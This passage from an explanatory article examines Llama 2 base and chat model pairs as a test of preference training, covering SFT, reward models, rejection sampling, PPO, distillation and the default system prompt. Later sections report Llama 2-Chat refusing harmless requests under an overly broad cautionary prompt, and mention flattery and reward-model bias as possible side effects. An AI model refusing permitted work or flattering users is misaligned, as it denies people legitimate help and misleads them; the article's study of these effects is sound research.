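# Llama 2 base and chat models as a test pair for the effects of preference training

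## What the Llama 2 pairs are and why researchers compared them

Llama 2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023. It came in three sizes, each with a base model and a chat model. Meta trained the base model only to predict how a text continues. It made the chat model, Llama 2-Chat, by training the base model for several more months to give helpful and safe answers. A base model and the chat model of the same size form a pair, and researchers outside Meta soon began running the same tests on both models in a pair to see what the further training had changed.

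Researchers were especially interested in preference training, in which people choose between two answers and the model is trained on their choices. They suspected that it had side effects, including misplaced confidence, flattery, needless refusals, and answers that all sound alike. The Llama 2 pairs looked like a good way to check, but the chat models also differ from the base models in several other ways.

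### From base model to chat model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour, also called parameters) to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens from public sources. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because both kinds of page exist.

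Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example answers to prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token method, except that only the answer's tokens count towards the error. Meta collected 27,540 such examples. Good examples take effort to write, and Touvron and colleagues argue that a model trained on them can write no better than the most skilled annotators. But people can judge between two answers they couldn't have written themselves, which is the reason for the next step.

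In that step annotators write a prompt, read two answers to it from different versions of the model, and pick the one they prefer. Meta gathered over a million of these comparisons. A developer can't ask a person about every answer the model produces during training, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the annotators. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Its basic training loss is

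$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

Preference optimization then uses these scores to change the chat model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When a reward model supplies the scores in this way, the usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reinforcement learning algorithm that Meta used last, the quantity to maximise is

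$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the model's answer to the prompt $p$, and $\tilde{R}_c$ is the reward models' rescaled score. The second term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has drifted from the starting model, $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, a model can learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Another method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

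Meta's training was more complicated than this sequence. Meta ran several rounds of RLHF and included safety training in both the supervised and preference stages.

### The release and its attractions

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and made the weights of the base and chat models free for research and commercial use. They were available through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and through Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models. The release gave outsiders three pairs to work with, at 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Meta also trained base and chat models at 34B and reported their scores in the paper, but it held back the weights because it had not had time to red-team the models sufficiently, which means deliberately attacking them to find harmful outputs.

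The best-known chat models of mid-2023 were closed. Researchers could send ChatGPT a prompt and read the reply, but they could not download the version that existed before it was trained to chat. With Llama 2, they could download both the base model and the chat model. Anyone with the weights could also read the probability a model gave to each possible next token. These probabilities help test, for example, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because they provide a number for the confidence without asking the model to describe itself.

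Meta also described its training method at unusual length, in a paper of more than 70 pages that includes learning rates, the amounts of data and the reward formula above. A researcher who found a difference between the base and chat models could look up what training had happened in between. However, Meta did not release any checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from partway through the chat training.

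An effect that appears in all three sizes of the Llama 2 pair is less likely to be a fluke, but this agreement is weaker evidence than three separate training runs would give. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one of the RLHF methods, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one that scores highest and trains on it. Touvron and colleagues sampled answers only from the 70B chat model, then trained the smaller chat models on those answers, so a quirk of the 70B model could reappear in the other two.

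### Meta's own comparison

Touvron and colleagues at Meta made the first comparison of the base and chat models. They ran both on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite a common misconception. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, fine-tuned as judges, rated whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The main score is the share of answers that were both, because a model could otherwise score well by giving noncommittal answers. The second test was ToxiGen, in which each prompt mentions one of 13 minority groups and a classifier labels the model's output as toxic or not.

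| Size | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.29% | 57.04% | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13B | 41.86% | 62.18% | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34B (not released) | 43.45% | 67.20% | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70B | 50.18% | 64.14% | 24.60% | 0.01% |

Higher is better on TruthfulQA and lower is better on ToxiGen. The 7B chat model beat the 70B base model on TruthfulQA, so the further training raised the score more than a tenfold increase in size did. At 70B, the share of truthful answers rose from 53.37% to 67.07% while the share of informative ones barely moved, from 96.21% to 97.06%, so evasion doesn't explain the gain. On ToxiGen, size made no consistent difference to the base models, and the chat models' toxic output fell to nearly zero.

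Meta attributes both improvements to "instruction fine-tuning" in its appendix. That phrase usually means the supervised stage, but it can also loosely cover all training after pretraining, including RLHF, the most distinctive part of the process. The benchmark tables list scores only for the base models and the finished chat models, so they don't show which stage produced the improvements.

Each part of the training could plausibly have contributed to the TruthfulQA gain. Meta told the annotators who wrote the supervised examples to make them truthful and informative. The helpfulness comparisons may have rewarded correct answers over wrong ones. Safety training is a less obvious and perhaps underrated candidate. Meta's annotators wrote adversarial prompts built on false premises. For prompts in the misinformation category, Meta also instructed the model to immediately refute any misinformation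 in the prompt, which is close to what TruthfulQA tests.

A little arithmetic shows why the released models can't settle the matter. Write $B$ for the 70B base model's score, $C$ for the chat model's, and $S$ for the score of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Then

$$C - B = (S - B) + (C - S) = 13.96 \text{ points}$$

Only $B$ and $C$ are known. Supervised fine-tuning might have produced the whole 14-point gain. It might also have produced 5 points and RLHF the other 9, or it might have produced 20 before RLHF lowered the score by 6. All three possibilities fit the two released models equally well, and testing the models on more questions would only measure the total more precisely. Even knowing $S$ would leave some uncertainty, because both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF included safety material.

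Another problem with ToxiGen is that the rate can't fall below zero. If the supervised stage had already brought toxic output close to zero, RLHF would show little or no effect on this test, even if it would have greatly reduced toxic output in a model that still produced it. Refusing to continue a hateful passage presumably also counts as non-toxic, so the near-zero rates may partly reflect more frequent refusals.

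The same tables include instruction-tuned models from two other developers, which improved far less over their base models on TruthfulQA than Meta's chat models did. MPT 7B went from 29.13% to 29.99%, and Falcon 7B from 25.95% to 28.03%. This is weak evidence that instruction tuning does little for truthfulness and that Meta's gains came from RLHF, because the other developers used different example data and different base models. Touvron and colleagues report that the quality of the examples made a notable difference to their own results.

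The Llama 2 chat models had both instruction tuning and preference training, so either could explain how they differ from the base models. Later studies that use the pairs have the same confound. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested how varied models' answers are in five pairs, each with a "non-aligned" and an "aligned" model. In four pairs, the non-aligned model had already had instruction tuning. In the Llama 2 7B pair, it was the raw base model, so comparing it with the chat model combined the effects of instruction tuning and preference training. One of the other four pairs consisted of two Tulu models built on the same Llama 2 base, one before and one after direct preference optimization (DPO). That comparison comes much nearer to isolating the effect of preference optimization.

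### How widely researchers used the pairs, and where they stand in 2026

The pairs were convenient, but it is harder to say how many studies relied on them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, describes the first two generations of Llama and the early models from the French company Mistral as the field's first platforms through most of 2023. In November 2023, when Llama 2 was still Meta's newest general-purpose family, about 25% of new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face built on Meta's models. Llama 2 was therefore a leading choice at the time, but it had strong competition. The report's download totals are less useful here because they combine all generations of Llama and include automated requests as well as downloads by people.

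Surveys of the research literature show a similar pattern. *Position* (2025), a study of open and closed models in healthcare, searched papers from all fields up to June 2024 and found 6,198 that named a specific language model in the title or abstract. Just over half named at least one open model, but that figure covers 103 different open models. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) covered a much narrower field up to the end of 2024 and counted 123 uses of a language model. Fourteen were of Llama models, mainly Llama 2 and the related coding model Code Llama, while 65 were of the ChatGPT family.

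All of these figures count use of a model, whether or not the work compared base with chat. Even a paper that includes both models in a pair may have another purpose. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) applied their own training method separately to the base and chat models at 7B and 13B to see how much it improved each. The evidence supports saying that Llama 2 was among the standard open models of 2023 and 2024 and that several research groups used its pairs. It isn't enough to estimate how many did, or to claim that most work on preference training used them.

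By 2026 other model families were more widely used than Llama 2. Lambert and Brand date the change to Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, released in April and July 2024, and then to Alibaba's Qwen family, whose version 2.5 was released that September. By February 2026 Qwen accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations, and all generations of Llama together accounted for 11%. Researchers comparing base and chat models have also moved to newer families. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tested six pairs, including Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, on specialist knowledge. The base models generally did better than their chat versions, but the size of the loss varied between families, and those two models sometimes lost little or even improved. A Llama 2 result is therefore a poor guide to how a newer pair would compare.

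Murthy and her colleagues still used the Llama 2 pairs in a study published in November 2024. It is unclear how often researchers choose them in 2026, though the adoption figures suggest that few would now start with them. The pairs may still have one advantage, which is that their pretraining data stop in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on text written by other language models. A base model pretrained on a lot of chatbot output has already picked up some of a chat model's habits, which makes any before-and-after comparison less clear. Llama 2's data may well include some text from earlier models, but most machine-written text came later.

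## What Meta did between the base model and the chat model

Meta kept gathering human judgments while it trained new versions of the chat model, so the data, the reward models and the chat models changed together.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Meta began the supervised stage with public instruction data, as it had for the first Llama models. Touvron and colleagues found many of these examples too uniform and too poor in quality to teach a model to hold a conversation. They set aside millions of them and used a smaller set from outside vendors instead. The results improved notably, and Meta stopped collecting after 27,540 examples.

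For each example, an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. The safety prompts were meant to provoke an unsafe reply. Training made two passes (epochs) through the data in batches of 64 sequences. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, started at $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

Meta's researchers also compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often just as good, and they concluded that more of the annotation effort could go into preference comparisons. The check was small and informal, but if the model already wrote about as well as its human examples before any preference training, the supervised stage may account for much of the difference between the base and chat models.

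### The comparisons

Annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, the last had 249,356, and the final four made up 55% of the total. Annotators chose between two answers and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other (the last option also covered "unsure"). Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines for each.

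A reward model becomes less accurate when the chat model starts writing answers unlike the ones the reward model was trained on. Meta therefore used its latest chat models to write the answers for each new batch of comparisons. As the models improved, annotators more often found the two answers close in quality. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones.

Meta's annotators compared answers from successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, so the training partly determined which answers they saw. A researcher who wanted to repeat only the preference stage on another base model would therefore need new comparisons of that model's answers.

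### Two reward models

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single score. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward models to have the same knowledge as the chat model, since a reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

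Meta also added a margin to the basic ranking loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator preferred the chosen answer more strongly. Meta tried a small version, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, and a version three times as large. If the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. If the annotator also rated the chosen answer significantly better, the loss rises to 0.69 with the small margin and 2.13 with the large one, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The small margin helped modestly, raising the reward model's agreement with annotators on held-out helpfulness comparisons from 62.5% to 63.0%.

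The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 80.7% when the annotator had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when the difference was negligible. Meta also trained the reward model on public comparison datasets from other organizations, so its scores reflected more than the judgments of Meta's own annotators. All the later training relied on these scores. If the reward model had a consistent bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, the chat model could acquire it even if the annotators didn't share it.

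### Five versions of the chat model

Meta called its preference-trained models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, it drew $K$ answers to each prompt from the most recent chat model and scored them with the best reward model available. Touvron and colleagues do not give the value of $K$, but they plot the highest reward among the samples for sample counts from 1 to 100.

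Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the previous version. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions, which Touvron and colleagues say fixed the problem, although they give no figures.

After V3, Meta also applied a method called Ghost Attention, because early chat models tended to stop following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns of conversation. Meta attached an instruction to every user message in a set of dialogues and used the latest chat model to generate answers. It then deleted the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tuned on the result, counting only the final answer towards the loss. In a human evaluation, a model without this training referred correctly to the instruction in 10% of cases by the fourth turn and in none by the sixth.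 A model with the training did so in every case up to the twentieth turn. Ghost Attention is therefore another round of supervised training, on the model's own answers, in the middle of what Meta calls RLHF.

After V4, Meta applied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to the checkpoint that rejection sampling had produced. In rejection sampling, the model writes the whole training set before its weights change. In PPO, it writes one answer to each prompt in a batch, the weights change, and the changed model writes the next batch. The goal is to find the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the penalty for drift:

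$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D},\, g \sim \pi}\big[R(g \mid p)\big]$$

The average covers prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's own answers. $R$ is the reward given earlier, the score $\tilde{R}_c$ minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model $\pi_0$. For prompts that might draw an unsafe answer, $\tilde{R}_c$ uses the safety model's score instead of the helpfulness score.

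PPO also limits how much the model can gain from each batch. In the form given in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), a study of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. Meta set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once a token with positive $A_t$ has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain on that batch.

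Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, with 512 answers per iteration. On the 70B model an iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours. PPO could still have had a large effect despite being short compared with the months of development, because it came last and acted directly on the model's own answers.

The penalty probably restrained the model only weakly. Meta "whitened" the rewards, which normally means rescaling them so that their standard deviation is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.005, as it was for the 70B model, a drift of 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) lowers the reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues say the penalty measures drift from the "original policy", $\pi_0$, but it is uncertain which model that is. If it is the rejection-sampling checkpoint from which PPO started, the penalty did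 nothing to keep the chat model near the base model or the supervised one.

### How picking the best answer narrows a model

Rejection sampling can make a model's answers less varied even though its training step is ordinary imitation. The narrowing comes from the selection.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in a great many ways, and let $u$ be the share of its answers that get a lower reward than a given answer. The worst answers have $u$ near 0 and the best have $u$ near 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of $K$ random answers falls below $u$ only if all $K$ do, which has probability $u^K$. Its position therefore has density $K u^{K-1}$, which rises steeply towards the top. With $K = 10$, the best answer comes from the model's better half in all but one case in 1,024, and from its top tenth in 65% of cases.

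The KL divergence measures how far this new distribution has moved from the original:

$$D_{KL} = \int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \log\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\, du = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For $K = 10$ this gives $2.303 - 0.900 = 1.403$ nats. The distribution would move about as far, by $\log 4$ or 1.39 nats, if the model discarded the lower-scoring three quarters of its answers and kept the rest in their old proportions.

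Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each answer is very unlikely, as with long free-form replies. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at $K = 10$ is less than 0.0002 nats. The formula can be far off when there are few possible answers. In their example, a model gives each of two answers half the time, and the reward model scores one higher. Choosing the best of 10 raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer to 99.9%, but the divergence is only 0.69 nats.

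In the same example, a tiny difference in score is enough to turn an even split into near certainty. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND*, which presents a method for training a model to imitate its own best answers, that the selection depends only on how the answers rank. The outcome would be the same if the preferred answer scored only a thousandth of a point higher. A reward model with a slight but consistent preference can therefore have a large effect, and nothing in the procedure checks that the preference is correct.

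*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) observes that one round of imitation can at best make the model as good as the best of $K$ answers from the model it started with. The next round selects from answers that have already gone through one selection. Sessa and colleagues show that $M$ perfect rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of $K^M$ answers from the first model. With $K = 10$, two rounds are equivalent to the best of 100, with a bound of 3.62 nats, and three rounds to the best of 1,000, with a bound of 5.91 nats.

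Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied the limit of the same process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They proved that if a model trains repeatedly on its own selected outputs, its average reward approaches the maximum and the variance of its reward falls to zero. In the limit, the model gives only top-scoring answers. But if many different poems share the top score, the model can in theory keep writing all of them, so it can lose variety in reward without losing as much variety in content.

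Meta's procedure was messier than the theory because the reward model and the prompts changed from round to round, and because fine-tuning on a finite set of winners imitates them imperfectly. Adding the best answers from earlier versions may also have slowed the narrowing. *DIVE* (2025), a method for repeated preference training, pools data from all earlier rounds partly to preserve variety. Variety also doesn't always fall from the start. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model trained repeatedly on filtered samples of its own maths solutions, and the diversity of its solutions rose over the first two rounds, then levelled off or declined slightly. The mathematics gives a good reason to expect some narrowing in Llama 2-Chat, but it isn't enough to calculate how much, especially without the value of $K$.

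### Why the three sizes are not three repeats

Meta trained the 7B and 13B chat models on selected answers from the 70B model, a method called distillation, so the three base-chat pairs do not repeat the same experiment at different sizes. Touvron and colleagues left further analysis of distillation's effect for future work.

The calculation above describes a model that imitates its own best answers, as the 70B model did. For the 7B model there is a second source of change. Write $\pi_{70}^{(K)}$ for the distribution of the 70B model's selected answers. Its distance from the 7B model is

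$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{70}^{(K)} \,\|\, \pi_7\big) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{70}^{(K)} \,\|\, \pi_{70}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{70}^{(K)}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{70}(y)}{\pi_7(y)}\right]$$

The first term is the effect of selection, which is at most 1.40 nats when $K = 10$. The second is how much the two models' outputs would differ even without selection, and $K doesn't limit it. The larger model will also have learned facts that the smaller one didn't. Fine-tuning a 7B model on answers that contain such facts might train it to make claims without a good basis, which could harm its calibration (the match between its confidence and its accuracy) in a way that size alone would not explain.

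PPO differed as well. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. If training ran all the way to the optimum of the PPO objective, the result would be

$$\pi^*(g \mid p) \propto \pi_0(g \mid p)\, \exp\big(\tilde{R}_c(g \mid p)/\beta\big)$$

If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.01, the higher-reward answer would be 2.7 times as likely as the other at the optimum with the higher $\beta$, and 7.4 times as likely with the lower. Meta stopped after a few hundred iterations, so the models probably never came near these ratios, but the lower $\beta$ still restrained the larger models less.

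If an effect shrinks or grows between 7B and 70B, model size is only one possible cause. The 70B model was also trained on its own selected answers, with half the drift penalty used for the 7B model.

### Where each version started

A remark in the Llama 2 paper complicates the sequence from supervised model to V5. Preference training changed the best sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness), and Touvron and colleagues write that this change happens "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version".

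Taken literally, this means Meta went back to the pretrained weights for every version and trained again on the newest data. *CUA-Master* (2026), a training method for models that operate computers, also restarts each supervised round from the same base checkpoint, adding the new data to the old, to avoid drift. Meta's decision to bring back answers from earlier versions would fit this reading. But "base model" could also be a loose name for the supervised model, and elsewhere the Llama 2 paper describes "iterative model updates", which sounds more like continuing from the latest weights. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a software framework for RLHF, implements rejection sampling this second way, by fine-tuning the current model.

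Under either reading, the narrowing can build up from round to round, because the answers always came from the most recent chat model. Even a version that started from fresh weights would be trained on data shaped by the earlier selections.

The choice affects what we could learn from an intermediate checkpoint. If Meta continued from the latest weights, V4 is a stage the final model passed through, and the difference between V4 and V5 is the effect of the last round of training. If Meta restarted each time, V4 and V5 are separate models trained from the same starting point, and the difference between them would combine the effects of the new data, the new reward model and the addition of PPO.

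### Adding up the stages

Suppose for simplicity that Meta did continue from one stage to the next. Call the base model $M_0$, the supervised model $M_1$, the model after rejection sampling $M_2$ and the final chat model $M_3$. Let $m(M, f)$ be a model's score on some test with prompt format $f$, where $b$ is the plain format that researchers use for the base model and $c$ is the chat format, including any system prompt. The difference that a study of the pair reports is then

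$$
\begin{aligned}
m(M_3, c) - m(M_0, b) ={}& \underbrace{m(M_1, b) - m(M_0, b)}_{\text{supervised fine-tuning}} + \underbrace{m(M_2, b) - m(M_1, b)}_{\text{rejection sampling}} \\
&+ \underbrace{m(M_3, b) - m(M_2, b)}_{\text{PPO}} + \underbrace{m(M_3, c) - m(M_3, b)}_{\text{prompt}}
\end{aligned}
$$

As with the TruthfulQA gain, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total doesn't determine the separate training terms. Only the prompt term can be measured with the released weights, by running the chat model in both formats. Subtracting it from the total gives the combined effect of all the training, but not the effect of each stage. Safety tuning and Ghost Attention have no separate terms because Meta carried them out within the other stages.

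Even if every checkpoint were available, the effect of a stage would still depend on what came before it. In an invented example, a base model refuses 2% of a set of harmless requests. Supervised tuning alone raises that to 20%, preference optimization alone raises it to 5%, and the two together raise it to 50% in either order. Preference optimization therefore adds 30 percentage points if it comes after supervised tuning, but 3 if it comes first. Both figures are correct, so "the effect of preference optimization" is ambiguous unless one specifies the starting model.

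There are good reasons to expect this kind of dependence in Llama 2. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, argues that supervised fine-tuning gives RLHF the robust starting model it needs to work well. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues points the same way. For a reward $r$ whose highest possible value is $r_*$, they show that one round of selection and retraining takes the model from distribution $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$ with

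$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \geq \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The guaranteed gain is proportional to how much the rewards varied before the round. If an earlier stage has already removed most of the bad answers, the next round has less variation to select from. The same round can therefore appear more effective early in training than late.

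For some purposes, the total difference between Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat is all that matters. It is enough to judge whether the chat model is more truthful, or whether to use the base model for a task that needs varied text. It is also the right measure of what Meta's post-training (everything after pretraining) did as a whole. The pair is well suited to measuring this because the two models share the same pretraining, which is usually the largest difference between one language model and another. A study is mistaken, however, if it measures the total difference and reports it as the effect of RLHF.

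### Does rejection sampling count as preference optimization?

Even a clean measurement of Meta's RLHF stage would leave open how much of that stage counts as preference training. Most of the RLHF versions used only rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate a set of good answers with the same loss as supervised fine-tuning.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning can be called preference optimization because of how the answers were chosen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists rejection sampling among the methods of preference fine-tuning, though it notes that the method uses the same loss as instruction tuning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents it as the optimization step that reinforcement learning later replaces. Sessa and colleagues show that choosing the best of $K$ answers is the exact solution to an RLHF problem with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1/(K-1)$,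 if the reward depends essentially on an answer's rank. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers moves the model towards that solution.

However, rejection sampling never trains the model on the answers that lost, so bad answers become rarer only because good ones become more common. PPO lowers the probability of answers that do worse than expected, and DPO lowers that of the rejected answer in each pair. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which proposes a way to train on bad answers too, argues that a model trained without them stays closer to the distribution its training answers came from until developers draw a new sample. Rejection sampling also lacks an explicit KL penalty. *Agent Q* (2024), a study of agents that browse the web, notes that the number of training rounds is the only restraint on such methods, and that they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning.

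The loss function seems the wrong basis for deciding what counts as preference optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a model for mathematics, includes a version of rejection sampling that keeps the answers with the correct final result. The training step is the same as Meta's, but it doesn't involve anyone's preferences. Meta's version was a form of preference optimization because a reward model picked the answers. It fits the broad definition, which covers any training that moves a model towards preferred answers.

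In Llama 2-Chat's RLHF stage, Meta mostly trained the model to imitate selected answers over several rounds, then ran PPO briefly. Even a finding that somehow isolated this stage would therefore be weak evidence about a model trained with PPO throughout, or with DPO. The term "RLHF" fits the 7B and 13B models even more loosely, because they imitated a larger model's answers and would have learned some of the same things even if Meta had picked those answers at random.

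## The default system prompt and the chat template

Llama 2-Chat also came with a default system prompt, which changed its behaviour without any training. A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. At release, Meta's code put the default prompt before every conversation with a chat model unless the developer supplied a different one. The base models had no such prompt, so any difference between a base model and its chat version under Meta's defaults could come from the prompt as well as the weights.

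### What Meta asked for

The default prompt has two short paragraphs. In the first, Touvron and colleagues tell the model that it is "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and should be as helpful as it can "while being safe". They rule out "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content" and ask for answers that are "socially unbiased and positive in nature". In the second, they tell the model that if a question makes no sense or contains factual errors, it should explain the problem, and that it should not give false information when it doesn't know the answer.

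The safety wording is the part of the prompt most directly relevant to refusal. It bans a broad list of content, with no exception for fiction, history or harmless uses of alarming words. On a cautious reading, for example, "dangerous" could cover a question about how to gut a fish.

The request for positive answers could affect variety as well as tone. It could steer the model away from bleak or bitter stories, so twenty stories written with it might resemble each other more than twenty written without it, even though the weights are the same. The model might also praise a user's bad poem, which a sycophancy test would count as flattery.

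The prompt's second paragraph could change how often the model agrees with people and how confident it appears. The instruction to correct mistaken questions should make the model less likely to go along with a user who starts from a false claim. The instruction about false information may lead it to say "I don't know" more often, which would take some probability away from other answers and could affect calibration measured from token probabilities. These are predictions from the wording, and the best evidence on the prompt's effects concerns refusal.

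### How the prompt reaches the model

The chat template is the set of markers that show the chat model where to find the system prompt, the user's messages and its own answers. In Llama 2's template, one pair of markers surrounds each user message, and another surrounds the system prompt, which sits inside the first user message. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that chat models continue a sequence of tokens just as base models do. The markers work because the chat model saw them during fine-tuning. In the instructions for their code, Touvron and colleagues warn that the chat models need the exact markers, spaces and line breaks to perform as expected.

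Mistakes in the format can be hard to notice. *A guide to prompting Llama 2* (cbh123, August 2023) replaced the markers with the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:". The 13B chat model's first reply looked normal, but in a longer conversation the model began its reply with "Assistant:".

A missing template can also change a safety result. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested whether models would carry out 440 unsafe requests. Without the template's markers, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma models carried out 7 to 30 percentage points more of them, while Llama 3 models barely changed. A researcher who gives Llama 2-Chat raw text, to match the input of the base model, may therefore underestimate how much the training increased refusals.

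### Meta withdraws the default

Users soon complained that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests. In a notice in their code repository, Touvron and colleagues acknowledged the false refusals and cited "overly broad instructions" to be cautious as one cause. They recommended running the models without a system prompt by default. Pull request 626 removed the default prompt but kept its text as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment with it.

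Meta proposed removing the default prompt within 27 days of the release on 18 July 2023, though it may have adopted the change slightly later. The guide by cbh123, posted on 14 August, links to a version of the pull request and has a section on removing the prompt.

One of the complaints came from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) in *XSTest*, a set of questions that test for false refusals. They report that Meta removed the prompt in response to an early version of their paper and other criticism. They call the model with the prompt Llama2.0 and the model without it Llama2.1, although the weights are identical.

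### Why the name of the weights is not enough

Many people ran Llama 2 through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which handled the default prompt separately from Meta's own code. Hugging Face wrote the full prompt and the chat markers into its Llama tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens. In late 2023, its staff posted a template in reply to a user called njbrake. The template used the researcher's system prompt if there was one. Otherwise, it inserted Meta's default prompt if a particular switch was on and nothing if it was off. In another copy of the tokenizer code, the switch is off unless the user turns it on.

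Hugging Face later removed the library's built-in chat templates. The forum thread *As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed*, which includes a reply from John6666 (2025), dates the change to version 4.44. Since then, researchers have had to use the template distributed with a model or supply their own. The same code could therefore have produced a different prompt in 2025 than in 2023, or no prompt at all.

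A user on Hugging Face's forum got good answers from the company's hosted copy of the 7B chat model but strange links from the same model on a local computer. A reply suggested checking the switch for the default system prompt. That may have been the cause, but the user had also arranged the chat template's markers incorrectly and applied a strong penalty for repeating words.

Copies of the prompt differed in small ways too. In *Fix system message*, tju01 pointed out that the prompt in a public demo began with a line break that Meta's lacked. The extra line break may well have made no difference, but Röttger and colleagues found cases where minimal changes to the system prompt or the question turned a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

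Researchers also kept using the old prompt after Meta withdrew it. In October 2024, *Precision Knowledge Editing* tested the 7B chat model with almost all of the prompt's text, and gave a Mistral model a different safety prompt. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used only the first two sentences with the official chat models it tested. *SORRY-Bench* ran most of its models without any system prompt. These are all reasonable choices, but readers can't tell which one was made from "Llama-2-7b-chat" in a methods section. It helps if the paper prints the whole input, or at least the system prompt and the software version.

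Llama 3.1 had a similar problem. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, the user yuchenlin noted that a template update had added a system message containing the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date. Researchers who reran an old experiment after the update could have changed the prompt without knowing it.

### XSTest with and without the prompt

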